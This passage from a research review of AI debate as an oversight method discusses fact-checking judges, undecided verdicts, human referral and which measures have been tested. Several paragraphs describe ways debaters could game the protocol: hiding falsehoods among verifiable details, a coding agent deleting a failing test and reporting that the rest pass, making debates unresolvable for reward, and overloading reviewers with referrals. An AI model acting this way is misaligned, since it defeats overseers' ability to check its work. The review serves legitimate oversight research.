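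The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater and received a "no". For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The answer should have been "not addressed", but the judge was told "no" and lost confidence in the honest debater.

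The smaller judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its cases, it confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took that as support for the debater's answer.

These results don't show that fact-checking is harmful in general. The checking model made avoidable mistakes, and the larger judge was already right 98% of the time, so it had little to gain. Both judges were also weak by current standards. But people can make the same error of trusting someone more after confirming an unimportant detail.

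The record could help the judge choose what to check. In the bridge debate, checking the council's current limit would settle the main dispute. The judge would learn nothing new by confirming that the engineers inspected only the deck, because Alice had already conceded it. Before asking, the judge could also write down how each possible answer would affect the verdict. Nobody has tested whether this prevents the errors in the Llama experiment.

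A stricter approach is to count only relevant checks, as in Zhang and colleagues' protocol. A debater would then get no credit for a confirmed detail about something else.

Debaters can exploit checks by filling their speeches with true, easily confirmed details and putting the falsehood where no tool can test it. They may also tamper with the test, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test and truthfully reports that all the remaining tests pass. Tiwari and colleagues' software counts the tests and blocks any change that reduces their number unless a person has approved it. It stopped all nine forms of cheating that they scripted, but no language model took part in the evaluation. They acknowledge that a reviewer can still approve a weak set of tests.

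### Undecided verdicts

If nobody can find out the bridge's current limit, the judge could decline to choose a winner. This avoids a confident verdict reached because one side had no turn to reply, but the person who asked still needs to know whether to send the lorry.

Existing tie options don't necessarily let a judge mark a point as unresolved. *Debatrix* (2024) describes a model judge that analyses a debate speech by speech, and its instructions allow a tie when more than one debater gives the best performance. A judge may think Bob debated better and still be unable to tell whether the limit has changed.

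Undecided verdicts can give a debater who expects to lose an incentive in training to make claims that nobody can answer. Suppose these verdicts give each side half the reward, and Bob expects to win only 30% of his debates. If he can make every debate undecided by adding a relevant, unanswerable claim, his average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The imaginary replies described earlier would make this easier, because any such claim would automatically leave the verdict open.

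Courts usually avoid the problem by deciding in advance which side loses if the evidence is balanced. Lawyers call this the burden of persuasion. Someone deciding whether to send a lorry across a bridge might reasonably place this burden on Alice, so that the lorry doesn't cross unless she has made her case.

The same rule would be dangerous in training. Bob could win any debate by leaving one objection open at the end, and Alice would earn no more for correct answers than for wrong ones. If the burden fell on whoever made the open claim, Bob would no longer have that incentive, but he would lose even when he found a real flaw late. Developers could discard undecided debates, but a debater who expected to lose would still want to leave the debate undecided. Discarding these debates would also remove many of the hard cases that training most needs to cover.

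### Passing the point to a person

A person can investigate an open claim in ways the debate's judge can't, such as phoning the council. People may also learn more from the arguments than a small model does, as they did in Carro and colleagues' experiment. But those people read whole debates on subjects chosen for the study. They might do worse with a single disputed claim from a field they don't understand.

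The human time needed would grow quickly in training. A run of 100 steps with 512 debates each has 51,200 debates. If one in twenty went to a person, people would have to decide 2,560 cases, which would take about 427 hours at ten minutes each.

The person also needs enough of the record to understand why the claim matters. Someone told only that Bob says the limit is 30 tonnes might confirm that limit for a nearby bridge instead of the one in question, and wrongly settle the debate in Bob's favour.

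A debater who expects to lose could dispute every claim to send more cases to human reviewers, either to delay the verdict or in the hope that tired reviewers will make mistakes. Tiwari and colleagues' rule of three objections limits how long an argument can continue, but a debater who knows the rule also knows how many objections will force a referral. Penalizing debaters for unsuccessful referrals would discourage this tactic, though it might also discourage honest debaters from asking for help with a hard question.

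### What researchers have tested

Researchers have tested parts of several of these measures, but usually for another purpose.

| Measure | Closest test in AI oversight | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Record of claims | Models reconstructing the links between arguments | Giving the record to a debate judge |
| Ban on new final claims | None found; the rule comes from human debating | Applying it to AI debaters |
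| Simultaneous final speeches | Several experiments with simultaneous speeches throughout | Using them to stop trained critics from saving an attack |
| One more reply | Rebuttals in training and selection experiments, with mixed results | Granting a reply only to a marked claim |
| Fact check | The Llama experiment, where a few checks increased errors | Using the record to choose what to check |
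| Undecided verdict | Parrish and colleagues' human judges, who could abstain | Linking it to claims that nobody could answer |
| Referral to a person | Tiwari and colleagues' scripted software tests | Using it in AI debates |

The record would be the easiest to test next, because it doesn't require any new debates. Researchers could take existing transcripts with known answers and give them to some judges alone and to others with the record. A third group could get the transcripts with a record that lists the claims and replies but doesn't say who had a turn left. If that group did as well as the judges with the full record, the benefit would have come from tidier notes rather than from knowing which claims nobody had a turn left to answer.
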